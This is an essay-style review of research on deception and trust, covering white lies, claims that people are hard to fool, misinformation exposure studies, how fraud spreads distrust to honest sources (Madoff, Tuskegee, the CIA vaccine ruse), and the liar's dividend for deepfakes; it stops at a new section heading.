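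In the discussion of *White Lies*, an intensive care nurse said she often told embarrassed patients that she didn't mind cleaning up after them, even when she was hungry and overdue for a break. She wanted them to keep calling her, because one call in ten might be important. Another commenter suggested truthfully telling patients that they should call because they could not judge which problems were serious. Someone else replied that he would take this as confirmation that he was a nuisance, and would be no more likely to call.

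A general rule of silence can make a lie unnecessary. An example from the same discussion is a man who secretly does not want to give his brother a kidney. A doctor could protect him by falsely saying he is not a match, but a hospital that never reveals potential donors' test results can protect him without lying. The rule has to cover every case, because if the hospital withheld results only when a donor was unwilling, the brother could guess the reason.

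*White Lies* still calls for complete honesty in science and intellectual debate. Its author and the defenders of strict honesty therefore disagree mainly about which statements fall within that domain. Few people build theories on what a nurse says about her mood, but donors rely on a charity's claims about its results, even in an advertisement.

Some dissenters say that the best rate of truth-telling is an empirical question, and that it could be higher or lower than the current rate. Defenders of strict honesty answer that individuals are poor judges of when a lie will help, because the benefit to the liar is usually obvious while the harm to others is spread out and easy to miss. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of such norms, for example by comparing the accuracy of beliefs in similar groups with strict and loose rules. Both sides have relied on argument and on testimony from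 people who chose to join these communities.

Defenders of strict honesty can also point to Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent donor to effective altruism whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. A US jury convicted him of fraud the following year. Defenders see his case as a warning against setting aside ordinary virtues because a calculation seems to favour it. Others think effective altruists trusted one another too readily. Both views could be right, because a norm against lying does little to stop a fraudster unless somebody checks what he says.

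## The view that people are hard to fool and the damage is overstated

Strict honesty matters less if most lies persuade nobody. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by priests, politicians or advertisers. Other sceptics add that people rarely come across falsehoods, and that alarm about them does harm by making people doubt what is true.

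Most of the research concerns misinformation, which is any false or misleading information, including both honest errors and lies.

### Why evolution should have made people hard to fool

Listening to others has to help the listener on average, or evolution would favour people who ignore what they hear. Suppose a listener gains 1 point by believing a true report and loses 3 by believing a false one, and 70 per cent of reports are true. Someone who believes everything loses an average of 0.2 points per report and would do better to listen to nobody. Someone who believes all the true reports but only half of the false ones gains an average of 0.25. Mercier made this argument, without the numbers, in the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*. He concluded that people can safely be open to information only because they are vigilant about it.

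In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, Mercier suggested that our ancestors started out stubborn, paying attention to only a few kinds of signal, and gradually became more open. Even adult chimpanzees don't understand pointing, which human babies grasp soon after their first birthday. He compared the change to broadening a diet. A koala eats only eucalyptus leaves, while rats and humans will try almost anything and so have to be much more careful about what they eat. On this view, people whose judgement is impaired by tiredness or distraction should become harder to persuade. They should become more gullible if, as many people imagine, early humans believed everything and slowly evolved defences.

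Mercier's best example is the attempt to convert American prisoners during the Korean War. Their captors used torture and sleep deprivation, yet only 23 of about 4,400 prisoners chose to go to China afterwards. He thought probably none of the 23 were real converts, because they had collaborated in the camps and expected to be court-martialed at home.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert found evidence that seems to show people are easy to fool. He showed people statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "a ghoren is a jug", and then told them whether each was true. People he distracted at that moment tended to remember statements as true even when he had called them false. Gilbert concluded that people at first accept what they read and need effort to reject it. Mercier replied that participants knew nothing about Hopi, so they had nothing to check the statements against. People immediately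 reject "soft soap is edible", which they can check against what they already know.

*How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) describes how people normally check what they are told. They compare a message with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and means well, and weigh the arguments. When researchers give people a logic puzzle that most get wrong and then show them a good argument for the right answer, people change their minds quite easily.

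A deceiver can prepare for these checks. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepted that people are not very gullible but argued that this does not make deception rare, because people readily believe claims that fit their existing views and speakers who seem to have high status. Mercier once gave twenty euros to a man who claimed to be a doctor and said he had lost his wallet. Mercier explained that it is awkward to call a respectable stranger a fraud. The reviewer replied that every society has such conventions for swindlers to exploit, and that vigilant audiences may lead swindlers to put on more elaborate performances. The evolutionary argument also concerns small groups whose members mostly knew one another, so it gives less reason to expect good judgement about strangers online.

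### Why people say they believe absurd things

Mercier argues that vigilant people can accept wild conspiracy theories because they don't act on many of these beliefs. An employee who sees her boss shredding incriminating documents will probably be frightened and keep quiet, whereas conspiracy theorists announce their discoveries to everyone. Most people who accused Hillary Clinton's aides of abusing children in a pizza restaurant did no more than leave the restaurant one-star reviews.

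Some people who tell a survey that they believe such things don't believe them. *It's Our Epistemic Environment, Not Our Attitude Toward Truth, That Matters* (Levy, 2023) describes an experiment by Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks. After Donald Trump's press secretary falsely claimed that Trump's inauguration had drawn a record crowd, they showed Americans unlabelled photographs of that crowd and the crowd at one of Barack Obama's inaugurations. Some Trump voters said the obviously smaller crowd was larger. Better-educated Republicans were more likely to do this, presumably because they recognised the photograph and wanted to support their side.

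Other people give absurd answers for fun. Suppose that 2 per cent of 1,000 people believe that lizards run the world, and that 5 per cent of the rest say yes as a joke. Then 20 believers and 49 jokers will say yes, and the survey result will be about 7 per cent.

Levy thought that many conspiracy theorists are playing, even if they have forgotten that they are. Some claimed that the retailer Wayfair was selling kidnapped children, citing the girls' names given to its expensive cabinets. But he thought that insincere claims could still do harm. Someone who keeps reading that Democrats are Satanists may not believe it but may still come to suspect that Democrats are up to something. He also thought that many people sincerely reject climate science.

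The philosopher Dan Williams disagreed with Levy's view that sincere bad beliefs come mainly from epistemic pollution. Williams argued that humans evolved to be sophisticated and suspicious learners, so it is puzzling that they seem so easily misled about politics. He thought incentives explained this. A parent who is wrong about a medicine may end up with a sick child, but a voter's mistake about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, and she may lose friends if she disagrees with them. Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* concludes that people would reason better if those around them rewarded good reasoning.

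Levy doubted that low personal stakes could explain away sincere denial of climate change. Politicians who oppose action have children who will live with the results, so he inferred that most of these politicians mean what they say. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the politicians are pretending, but it is weaker against Williams, because incentives can produce sincere beliefs by affecting what people read and which arguments they question.

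Removing bad sources should help if pollution is the main problem, but people with a motive to believe something will look for replacements. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) cite evidence from Parler, a far-right social network that went offline after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Its users moved to similar sites, and people consumed about as much fringe content as before, which favours Williams. But the Beijing students in Chen and Yang's experiment changed their minds once they had an incentive to read uncensored news, so better sources can still influence people who have a reason to use them.

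### How well people judge the news

Pfänder and Altay combined 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. Fact-checkers had already identified nearly all of the false news. On a scale from 0 to 1, true news scored 0.60 on average and false news 0.36. Across the studies the gap was 1.12 standard deviations, which is large, and true news scored higher in 298 of 303 comparisons.

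Participants also leaned towards doubt. On average they underrated true news by 0.40 and overrated false news by 0.36. The difference was small, at 0.32 standard deviations across the studies.

Averages might hide many people who can't tell true news from false, so Pfänder and Altay looked at individual answers from 42,074 participants. About 80 per cent rated true news higher than false news, and 12 per cent did the reverse. People told true from false about equally well whether the news suited their own political side or their opponents. They were much more sceptical of news that suited their opponents, but were neither clearly too sceptical nor clearly too believing of news that suited their own side.

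These results make it hard to argue that most people can't tell truth from falsehood. They may still overstate people's ability, because asking someone to rate accuracy makes them think about it, and because the claims fact-checkers select may be unusually easy to recognise as false. In three of the papers, which used headlines taken straight from news outlets soon after publication, the 10,170 American participants were less discerning and leaned towards belief. Pfänder and Altay also could not rule out that participants had learned some of their skill from fact-checkers' past work.

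### How much falsehood people see

A falsehood can directly mislead only the people who come across it. Budak and colleagues reviewed studies of what people see online and found that most people see very little misinformation. Around the 2016 US election, 490 untrustworthy websites received 5.9 per cent of Americans' visits to news sites. When researchers counted television as well, fake news websites made up 0.1 per cent of what Americans watched and read.

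Large totals can make misinformation seem more common than it is. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the election, but those posts made up only 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their news feeds, or about one item in 25,000. Americans estimate that 65 per cent of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

During and just after the 2016 campaign, 1 per cent of Twitter users accounted for 80 per cent of exposure to links from dubious websites. If 1,000 such users saw 10,000 of these links in total, ten people would see 800 each, and everyone else would see about two. Budak and colleagues found that heavy consumers often already hold extreme views and seek this material out.

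Sceptics combine these findings to argue that people lose more by doubting true news than by believing false news. As a rough illustration, if a rating of 0.60 means a 60 per cent chance of believing an item, and every article on the untrustworthy websites is false, then out of 1,000 articles people would doubt roughly 376 true ones and believe roughly 21 false ones. The real difference is probably smaller, because people mostly read outlets they trust.

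The amount of misinformation researchers find depends heavily on how they define it. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, replied that misinformation is not negligible if it is defined reasonably broadly. A count of visits to untrustworthy websites leaves out a misleading headline in a respectable newspaper, a politician's false claim on television, and a drug company that publishes only the one trial that happened to favor its drug. Budak and colleagues partly agree, since they think politicians and mainstream media often bring false claims to far larger audiences than they reach online.

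Ecker and colleagues also maintain that misinformation changes important beliefs and behaviour. Ten months later, two of them helped write a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025). It still lists the extent of misinformation's effect on real-world behaviour as a significant open question.

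### Whether the alarm does harm of its own

If people doubt true news too much already, warnings about falsehood could make their judgement worse. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page. Depending on the group, these were fact-checks, tips on judging news, or news reports about misinformation. A control group saw unrelated posts. Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

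The table shows how far ratings fell compared with the control group, in points on the researchers' accuracy scale. A dash means they reported no statistically clear fall.

| Posts | US, false claims | US, true claims | Poland, false claims | Poland, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks that emphasise who made the claim | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.21 | – |
| Fact-checks that emphasise the claim itself | 0.37 | – | 0.29 | 0.16 |
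| Tips for spotting fake news | 0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips for spotting bias | – | 0.10 | – | 0.16 |
| News reports about misinformation | 0.14 | 0.13 | – | 0.13 |
| Similar reports that add that it is not widespread | 0.27 | 0.13 | – | 0.14 |

Only the two kinds of fact-check improved discernment, and only in the United States. In Poland, the ordinary news reports about misinformation made discernment worse. In Hong Kong, none of the posts had a clear effect.

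In the first row, belief in false claims fell more than three times as much as belief in true ones. But people read far more true claims than false ones. If the same falls applied to everything they read, the fact-checks would make their ratings more accurate overall only when more than about 23 per cent of it was false. At 5.9 per cent, the fact-checks would do more harm than good, unless believing a falsehood is usually much worse than doubting a truth.

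The study is weaker evidence of lasting damage. When Hoes and colleagues questioned the American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, and most of the posts had not changed people's trust in journalists, scientists or other institutions. People who see warnings every day might react differently, but showing people two posts cannot tell us whether they would.

Governments can also use alarm about falsehoods as an excuse to silence critics. The philosopher David Coady (2019), in *The Trouble With ‘Fake News’*, argued that the term "fake news" was more dangerous than anything it described. Malaysia, for example, passed a law that punished wholly or partly false news with up to six years in prison. According to *Misinformed about misinformation*, governments have arrested or imprisoned more than 120 journalists under misinformation laws since 2016.

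When a government jails reporters, its people lose some of those best placed to expose official lies, so this harm may be larger than anything Hoes and colleagues measured. It is harder to say how much of the harm is caused by alarm about fake news, because governments that want to punish critics often already have laws they can use. Coady reports that a Brazilian police official planned to use a national security law left over from the military dictatorship to prosecute fake news if no new law passed.

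### What the averages can miss

A small group can do great harm even if most people judge well. In December 2016 a man who believed the story about the pizza restaurant took a rifle there and fired it inside. Refusing a vaccine can also do much more damage when those who refuse live close together. If 500 of a region's 10,000 people refuse, 95 per cent of the region is still protected, but if all 500 live in one village, the disease can spread through it. Budak and colleagues accept this point and want researchers and social media companies to concentrate on the few people who see the most false and extreme material.

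Mercier doubts that false stories cause much of the opposition to vaccines. Some people in Britain opposed inoculation as soon as it became compulsory, about two centuries ago, and he says that every society since has had a similar minority. The reasons they give vary from place to place. Some once feared the smallpox vaccine would turn them into cows, and others now fear autism. He infers that people dislike the idea of injecting a healthy baby with something related to a disease, and then adopt whatever justification is available. His account explains why there is always some opposition, but a false story could still turn a hesitant parent into one who refuses.

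Experts and institutions can also be wrong, and people who sensibly trust them will then be wrong too. In 2002 and 2003, Judith Miller of *The New York Times* published many stories containing false claims about Iraqi weapons. Coady quotes her as saying that her job was to tell readers what the government thought, not to assess its information independently. Scientists are also sometimes persuaded too easily, as Jussim, Stevens and colleagues (2019) argued about social psychology in *Scientific Gullibility*.

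This is a serious problem for Mercier because he argues that people judge plausible news mainly by its source. He acknowledged that everything would stop working if the people who pass on information became unreliable. A reader who checked Miller's stories in the way Mercier describes would have found a plausible claim in a respected newspaper.

Studies of single headlines may also miss changes that build up over years. *Misunderstanding Misinformation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises researchers for checking the accuracy of individual posts instead of studying the larger stories those posts support. Someone might reject each of fifty false reports of election fraud and still end up less confident in elections. In *Misinformation and the epistemic integrity of democracy*, Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2023) think that disinformation campaigns are damaging shared knowledge.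 Budak and colleagues allow that even a small amount of misinformation could reduce public trust, especially if people overestimate how much there is.

The sceptics' evidence is also consistent with Hannah Arendt's fear that constant lying makes people unwilling to believe anything. Pfänder and Altay's participants leaned towards doubt. Mercier would expect this because he thinks evolution made people cautious, but Arendt might have attributed it to their being lied to. Ratings collected at one time can't show which of them is right, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated the news in a more honest society.

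The political results fit neither explanation neatly. Participants were too sceptical of news that suited their opponents, but not clearly so of news that suited their own side. A general caution, whether evolution or lying produced it, should have applied to both. Mercier has also suggested that propagandists can spread distrust only where there is already little trust. During the Second World War, he said, the German government tried to discredit the BBC because Germans no longer believed the government's own propaganda. He was much less sure how anyone could destroy trust in a source people already relied on.

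If lying does make people too suspicious, they may find it hard to recover. Harkness (2020) quotes Mercier's view that people more often fail to trust when they should than trust when they shouldn't, and adds that people learn whom to trust partly by trusting and sometimes being wrong. A parent who buys a fake syrup finds out when the fever doesn't fall, but one who refuses a real syrup never sees it work and so has no reason to trust the next bottle.

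## Does deception make people distrust honest sources?

Arendt, writing about constant lying, and Akerlof, writing about markets, both describe distrust spreading from deceivers to honest sources. Sceptics such as Mercier instead expect people to drop the sources that deceived them and rely more on those that have proved reliable.

When one source's dishonesty affects people's trust in sources that deceived nobody, economists call the effect a spillover. Some spillover is good reasoning. Suppose customers think there is a 90 per cent chance that the medicines regulator is doing its job, in which case 2 per cent of makers cheat, and a 10 per cent chance that it has stopped checking, in which case 30 per cent do. They should then put the chance that a particular maker cheats at about 5 per cent. If one maker is caught selling sugar water as medicine, customers have reason to suspect that the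 regulator has stopped checking, and they should raise their estimate for any other maker to about 20 per cent.

If customers already knew how common cheats were, and cheating depended only on each maker's character, they would learn nothing about other makers from the scandal. Sensible people should therefore extend their distrust to sources that share something with the deceiver, such as a regulator or a profession. Those who are alarmed about distrust spreading and those who are sceptical that it does disagree about how carefully people distinguish these sources from unconnected ones.

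### Deception by doctors

In July 2011, Pakistanis learned that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. The Taliban used the news to start a propaganda campaign against vaccines and the people who gave them.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared children born before and after the disclosure, in districts with more and less support for Islamist groups. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann expected parents in districts with more support to be more likely to believe the Taliban. Suppose vaccination fell from 70 to 50 per cent in those districts and from 70 to 65 per cent elsewhere. The 5-point fall elsewhere could have many causes, so using a method called difference-in-differences, they would attribute only the extra 15 points to the ruse and the propaganda.

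Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the fall at 12 to 20 per cent for each standard deviation of support for Islamist parties. This large spillover left children without protection that real vaccinators were offering.

It is harder to say how much of the fall the CIA's deception caused by itself. The Taliban had been trying to discredit vaccination since the early 2000s, and the two economists wrote in a summary for the Cato Institute that the ruse made those older claims more credible. They compared districts by how receptive people were likely to be to the Taliban, so they could not separate the effect of the ruse from that of the propaganda. They would also have missed any loss of trust that was equal in every district. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that vaccination fell further among girls than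 among boys. Distrust of vaccinators alone does not explain that difference, which may also depend on what the rumours claimed or which children parents put first.

An estimate from an American case is more disputed. For decades, government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, observed Black men with syphilis while letting them believe they were being treated. The Incidental Economist's *Trust in doctors, care seeking, and men's health* recounts that many died without care for the disease. The public found out in 1972.

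In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker compared older Black men with other groups, before and after the Tuskegee study was disclosed in 1972, and at different distances from its victims. After the disclosure, older Black men closer to the victims distrusted medicine more, saw doctors less and died earlier. Alsan and Wanamaker estimated that life expectancy at 45 fell by up to 1.5 years for Black men, about 35 per cent of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

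A later reassessment, *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, rejects that conclusion. It accepts that the Tuskegee study could plausibly have made Black people distrust doctors, but calls the statistical methods faulty and finds no credible evidence that the disclosure raised mortality. The three-way comparison is fragile because it assumes that nothing else changed around 1972 only for older Black men near Tuskegee. The 1.5-year figure is therefore too uncertain to show how much harm such a deception does.

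Even if the estimate were right, it would not show that these men reasoned badly. They had learned that the government had allowed doctors to deceive men like them for years. A man who then avoided a good doctor may have drawn a fair conclusion from the evidence he had, even though avoiding the doctor would have harmed him.

### Fraud among investment advisers and scientists

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones, until it came to light in December 2008. In *Trust Busting*, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) took 10,276 victims' names from court records, worked out where the victims lived, and studied what other people in those places did with their savings.

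In areas with one standard deviation more victims of Madoff's fraud per head, clients withdrew an extra 4.9 per cent of the money their advisers managed. Gurun and colleagues estimate that investors withdrew about $363 billion across the industry. Later estimates of the fraud's size ran from $10 billion to $17 billion, so investors withdrew more than $20 from other advisers for every dollar that Madoff's victims lost. Advisers with clients in the worst-affected regions were over 40 per cent more likely to close, and four years later there was no sign of the money coming back.

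Investors still distinguished between financial firms. They withdrew the most from the firms most like Madoff's, and they withdrew less from advisers who also helped them plan their finances than from those who only invested for them. Gurun and colleagues attribute this second difference to the trust that such contact builds. At least 27 per cent of the withdrawn money went into bank accounts, but part of that move may reflect safety more than trust, because the US government insures bank deposits and savers therefore have less need to judge the banker.

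Gurun and colleagues inferred that distrust spread mainly through people who knew one another, because the reaction was local even though the fraud was national news. The rise in bank deposits faded within about ten miles of a branch, and withdrawals were concentrated in places with large Jewish populations. Madoff had drawn many of his victims from the Jewish community.

Madoff's fraud came to light during a financial crisis, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Florida had many victims, and its house prices fell more than those in most states. Madoff's victims were also unusually old and wealthy, and such people may become more cautious in any crisis. Gurun and colleagues still found the effect after allowing for local house prices and comparing areas with similar wealth, age and religion. They also checked that the two groups had followed similar paths before the fraud came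 out. These checks make the direction of the result fairly convincing, though the $363 billion total depends on extending a difference between areas to the whole industry.

Scientists can read the work for themselves, so they might sort their sources more carefully than investors do. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) covers 1,104 cases in biomedicine where a journal retracted a paper, withdrawing it from the scientific record. It compares about 60,000 earlier papers on closely related subjects with 110,000 papers from the same journals and periods.

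After a retraction, the related papers received about 6 per cent fewer citations than the comparison papers, and the gap grew over time. Retracted papers themselves lose more than 60 per cent of their citations. Related papers did not generally lose citations when a journal had retracted an article for plagiarism or because of a publisher's mistake, since neither casts doubt on the findings.

Scientists may have cited the related papers less because they learned that the line of research was less promising than it had looked, rather than because they disbelieved the papers. Azoulay and colleagues thought this was only part of the explanation. They found that among retracted papers with equally worthless results, citations to related work fell much more after fraud than after honest mistakes. Scientists in industry, who presumably care less about academic status, reacted much less than those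 in universities. Both findings suggest that some academics avoided a tainted subject to protect their reputations.

Fraud might also be better evidence than error that other papers in a field are unsound. Fierce competition might tempt people to cheat, for instance, and the losses were larger in crowded fields. But if reputation explains even some of the losses, a group can stop using honest work that its members still believe.

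Woo-Suk Hwang's fraud shows how much distrust can harm a field. In 2005 Hwang, a South Korean scientist, announced that his team had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. After the journal retracted the paper, South Korea reduced funding for stem-cell research for five years, and some scientists elsewhere left the field. In late 2007 Harvard researchers showed that some of the paper's lesser claims had been useful.

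After a fraud, scientists seem to judge the person as well as the subject. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger found that eminent scientists suffered a harsher penalty than less distinguished ones after a retraction for fraud or misconduct. They found no such difference after retractions for honest mistakes.

### Calling real evidence fake

Distrust of honest sources can also protect the guilty, an effect called the liar's dividend. Rini's argument about recordings depends on this effect. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in five experiments with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022 (*The Liar's Dividend*, 2024).

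Participants read about or watched a real incident in which a politician said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a reply, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely called the story fake. One version of the reply appealed to general uncertainty about what is true, and another blamed political opponents. A comparison group saw no reply.

Among participants who had read about the incident, the false claims raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when they appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when they attacked opponents. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Even people from the other party became less opposed.

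Video was much harder to dismiss. Only one of four tests found a clear gain for the politician, who attacked opponents in an experiment held just after the 2022 elections. Americans at that time apparently still relied on video when they doubted other evidence. But the comparison is slightly uneven, because a politician facing a written report only had to deny it, while one facing a video had to claim that it was a deepfake, which may sound less likely.

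The gain may also have little to do with the existence of fakes, and politicians may always have been able to get it by denying things. In another of the experiments, claims of misinformation raised support by only 0.06 standard deviations more than a plain denial did, a difference that could be due to chance.

Schiff and colleagues had also expected false claims to reduce trust in the media, but trust was no lower after a false claim than when the politician kept silent. It was 0.12 standard deviations lower than after an apology. Apologies could be raising trust, because a politician who apologises confirms that the reporters were right.

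*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found a liar's dividend for video too. In the experiment, 182 people in Germany, mostly students, watched real footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. They were asked to imagine that people online were calling the politician drunk, and then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology, and were more inclined to think the video was fake.

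This result conflicts with the earlier one less than it seems to. Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician kept silent, and apologizing for being drunk at work means admitting to it. In their statistical model, only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point advantage came from a stronger belief that the video was fake. Much of the rest could have come from the harm that the admission did to the politician. Trust in the media again did not change.

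Grohmann and colleagues collected their data in early 2024, and AI video has improved a lot since then. During the 2026 war in Iran, AI-generated videos were so common that some people took a real video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for a fake. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), participants asked to tell real videos from AI-generated ones mistook 36 per cent of the real ones for AI-generated.

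People who are looking for fakes are more suspicious than people scrolling through a news feed, so this figure probably overstates everyday doubt. But it may be fairly accurate when a politician calls a video a deepfake, because the claim prompts people to look for signs of one. The experiments from 2021 and 2022 are therefore weak evidence that false denials still do little to discredit video.

People can learn to spot fakes without becoming suspicious of everything. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, gave 1,200 Americans one of several kinds of short training, including written tips, demonstrations and practice with feedback. The best training improved participants' ability to recognise deepfake images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real ones.

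### What readers do when they learn about fakes

In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) found that the more false headlines people saw, the less they trusted the news afterwards. Each of the 2,735 American participants rated about 18 headlines, of which 17 to 83 per cent (about 3 to 15) were false. In a 2023 draft, Altay and colleagues also emphasised greater scepticism in judging news, but the published title mentions overconfidence instead, so the fall in trust seems to be the firmer result.

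The study shows that distrust can spread from false headlines to the news in general, but participants saw very high proportions of false headlines. Even 17 per cent is almost three times the share of news visits that went to untrustworthy websites around the 2016 US election. Participants also had to judge whatever the researchers showed them, while a reader at home who sees a string of false stories can go elsewhere.

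Studies of what people choose to read give more mixed results. *Misinformation in action* combined repeated surveys of Americans with records of their online activity. People who saw more fake news trusted mainstream media less, whichever party they preferred. But among moderates and conservatives, exposure also predicted more confidence in political institutions. Most of the fake news they saw leaned right, and their side was in power. They seem to have adopted the attitudes in the stories instead of becoming suspicious of everyone, although they may have held those attitudes already.

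News reports about misinformation can also lower trust in one source while raising it in another. According to *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, most such reports blame social media. In two experiments, people who read this coverage distinguished between sources, trusting news on social media less but print news more. Hoes and colleagues, by contrast, found that similar reports reduced belief in true claims. Lubag (2024), in *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust*, describes another study in which warnings and fact-checks lowered the credibility of accurate news. Perhaps readers direct their suspicion at a particular source when a report blames it, whereas a general warning gives them no reason to trust one source more than another.

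The best evidence on whether people act on such distrust comes from the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large and respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, Campante, Durante and colleagues gave 17,199 of its readers one of two quizzes (*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, 2026). One group saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-generated. The other saw similar pictures, all real, and had to say where they were taken. Readers got 28 per cent of the answers right in the AI quiz, compared with 88 per cent in the geography quiz.

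Readers who took the AI quiz worried more about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations, and had slightly less trust in every news source they rated, including the newspaper itself. The table shows trust on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Source | Trust after the geography quiz | Fall after the AI quiz | Fall as a share of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | 0.019 | 0.7% |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | 0.023 | 0.8% |
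| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | 0.049 | 6% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | 0.047 | 6% |
| TikTok | 0.26 | 0.020 | 8% |
| X | 0.25 | 0.031 | 12% |

Distrust spread to honest sources, but they lost a much smaller share of the trust they had. The overall fall in trust was also small, about 0.05 standard deviations, compared with the 0.1 that Campante and colleagues had reported in a 2025 version.

In the three days after the quiz, these readers visited the newspaper's pages 2.5 per cent more often than the other group. After five months, about three in 100 of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with four in 100 of the other group.

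Campante and colleagues explain this by noting that people choose between sources. Suppose a reader thinks that 95 per cent of what the newspaper publishes is accurate, and 60 per cent of what she sees on social media. After the quiz she lowers these figures to 93 and 45. She now trusts the newspaper less but has more reason to read it, because its lead over social media has grown from 35 points to 48. A survey that measured only trust would record a loss for the newspaper even though it had become more valuable to her. The argument holds only if the newspaper can keep fakes out better than its rivals. If fakes damaged every source equally, the newspaper would gain no advantage and readers would have less reason to pay for any news.

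About 94 per cent of the readers were subscribers, who already trusted the newspaper almost as much as the scale allowed, so we can learn little from the experiment about people who have no source they trust. Only heavy readers visited more often, and the increase was no longer statistically clear after the first five days. A survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no lasting effect on trust or worry. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer than the change in attitudes, perhaps because a reader who decides not to cancel does not have to keep making the decision. The quiz was a single reminder that fakes are hard to spot, and years of seeing real fakes could affect readers differently.

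### Liars who suspect other people

Deception may reduce trust among liars as well as victims and bystanders. *On Deception and Social Connection* describes three studies of how lying affects the liar. In the first, pairs of strangers talked on Zoom for 25 minutes. People who rated themselves as untrustworthy were more suspicious of their partners and felt less close to them.

Suspicious people might simply be more inclined to lie, so the second study randomly assigned some participants to lie and others to be truthful while they talked in pairs by text for 25 minutes. The liars rated their partners as less trustworthy. In the third study, people who said they lied more in daily life trusted others less and were lonelier. This was true even of lies meant to protect a relationship, such as telling a partner you like her dress.

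Only the second study can show that lying causes suspicion, but its result has another possible explanation. Participants who were told to lie knew that the researchers were giving such instructions, and could reasonably wonder whether their partners had received them too. Liars outside a laboratory learn nothing similar about the people they talk to.

If lying does make people trust others less, even a lie that nobody discovers can lead the liar to doubt an honest person. The effect could also reinforce itself if people who suspect others then feel free to lie. Experiments by Abeler and colleagues are modest evidence against this, since people who came to think that lying was more common did not lie more.

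### When distrust spreads and when people sort

Distrust spreads most to sources that resemble the deceiver. Madoff's fraud hurt the advisers whose business was most like his, and a retraction hurt the papers closest to it in subject. In both cases the distrust reached many honest people in the same category, but it fell well short of the distrust of everyone that Arendt feared.

People can more easily tell honest sources from dishonest ones when they have their own experience of them. Clients who had worked through their finances with an adviser could judge him by more than his resemblance to Madoff, and subscribers to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had read it before they took the quiz. A parent who meets a vaccinator for the first time has no such experience. Other people's lies may therefore reduce trust in a new honest source more than in an established one, though none of these studies tested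 this directly.

The same amount of distrust also does more harm when people have no substitute for the source they distrust. Investors could move their money to a bank, and readers could get their news from a newspaper. Parents in Pakistan who doubted the vaccinators could refuse the vaccine, but they could not easily get the same protection from someone they trusted more.

Deception probably causes more distrust when organised groups are also working to spread it. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021) thought that groups with a motive to spread mistrust could increase the damage from events like the CIA's ruse. In the liar's dividend experiments, trust in the media was no lower after a single politician's false claim than when the politician said nothing, but the experiments did not test the effect of hearing the claim every day for years.

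Knowing precisely what went wrong helps people keep trusting honest sources, because they can work out which other sources the problem affects. Scientists largely kept trusting related work when a paper was retracted for reasons that did not cast doubt on its findings, and people who had learned what to look for in a deepfake went on trusting real images.

Most of this evidence covers one kind of trust at a time, and much of it measures behaviour. A drop in vaccinations or investments shows that people relied less on honest sources, but not whether they had become worse at telling them from dishonest ones. The experiments that come closer to measuring that ability last minutes, while the withdrawals after Madoff's fraud lasted at least four years.

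The evidence for sorting also comes mostly from the United States and Germany, where people can turn to insured banks and established newspapers. People who have never had a trustworthy newspaper cannot turn to one when they begin to doubt the videos they see. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, notes that little research has examined how people react to deepfakes in fragile states, where they trust institutions less and face more propaganda. It warns that people there may dismiss unwelcome facts as fakes.

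## How many liars does it take to mislead a group?

Deceivers can also mislead a group whose members still trust one another. How many it takes depends on how the group combines its members' reports. The simplest way is to take a vote.

### Liars in a majority vote

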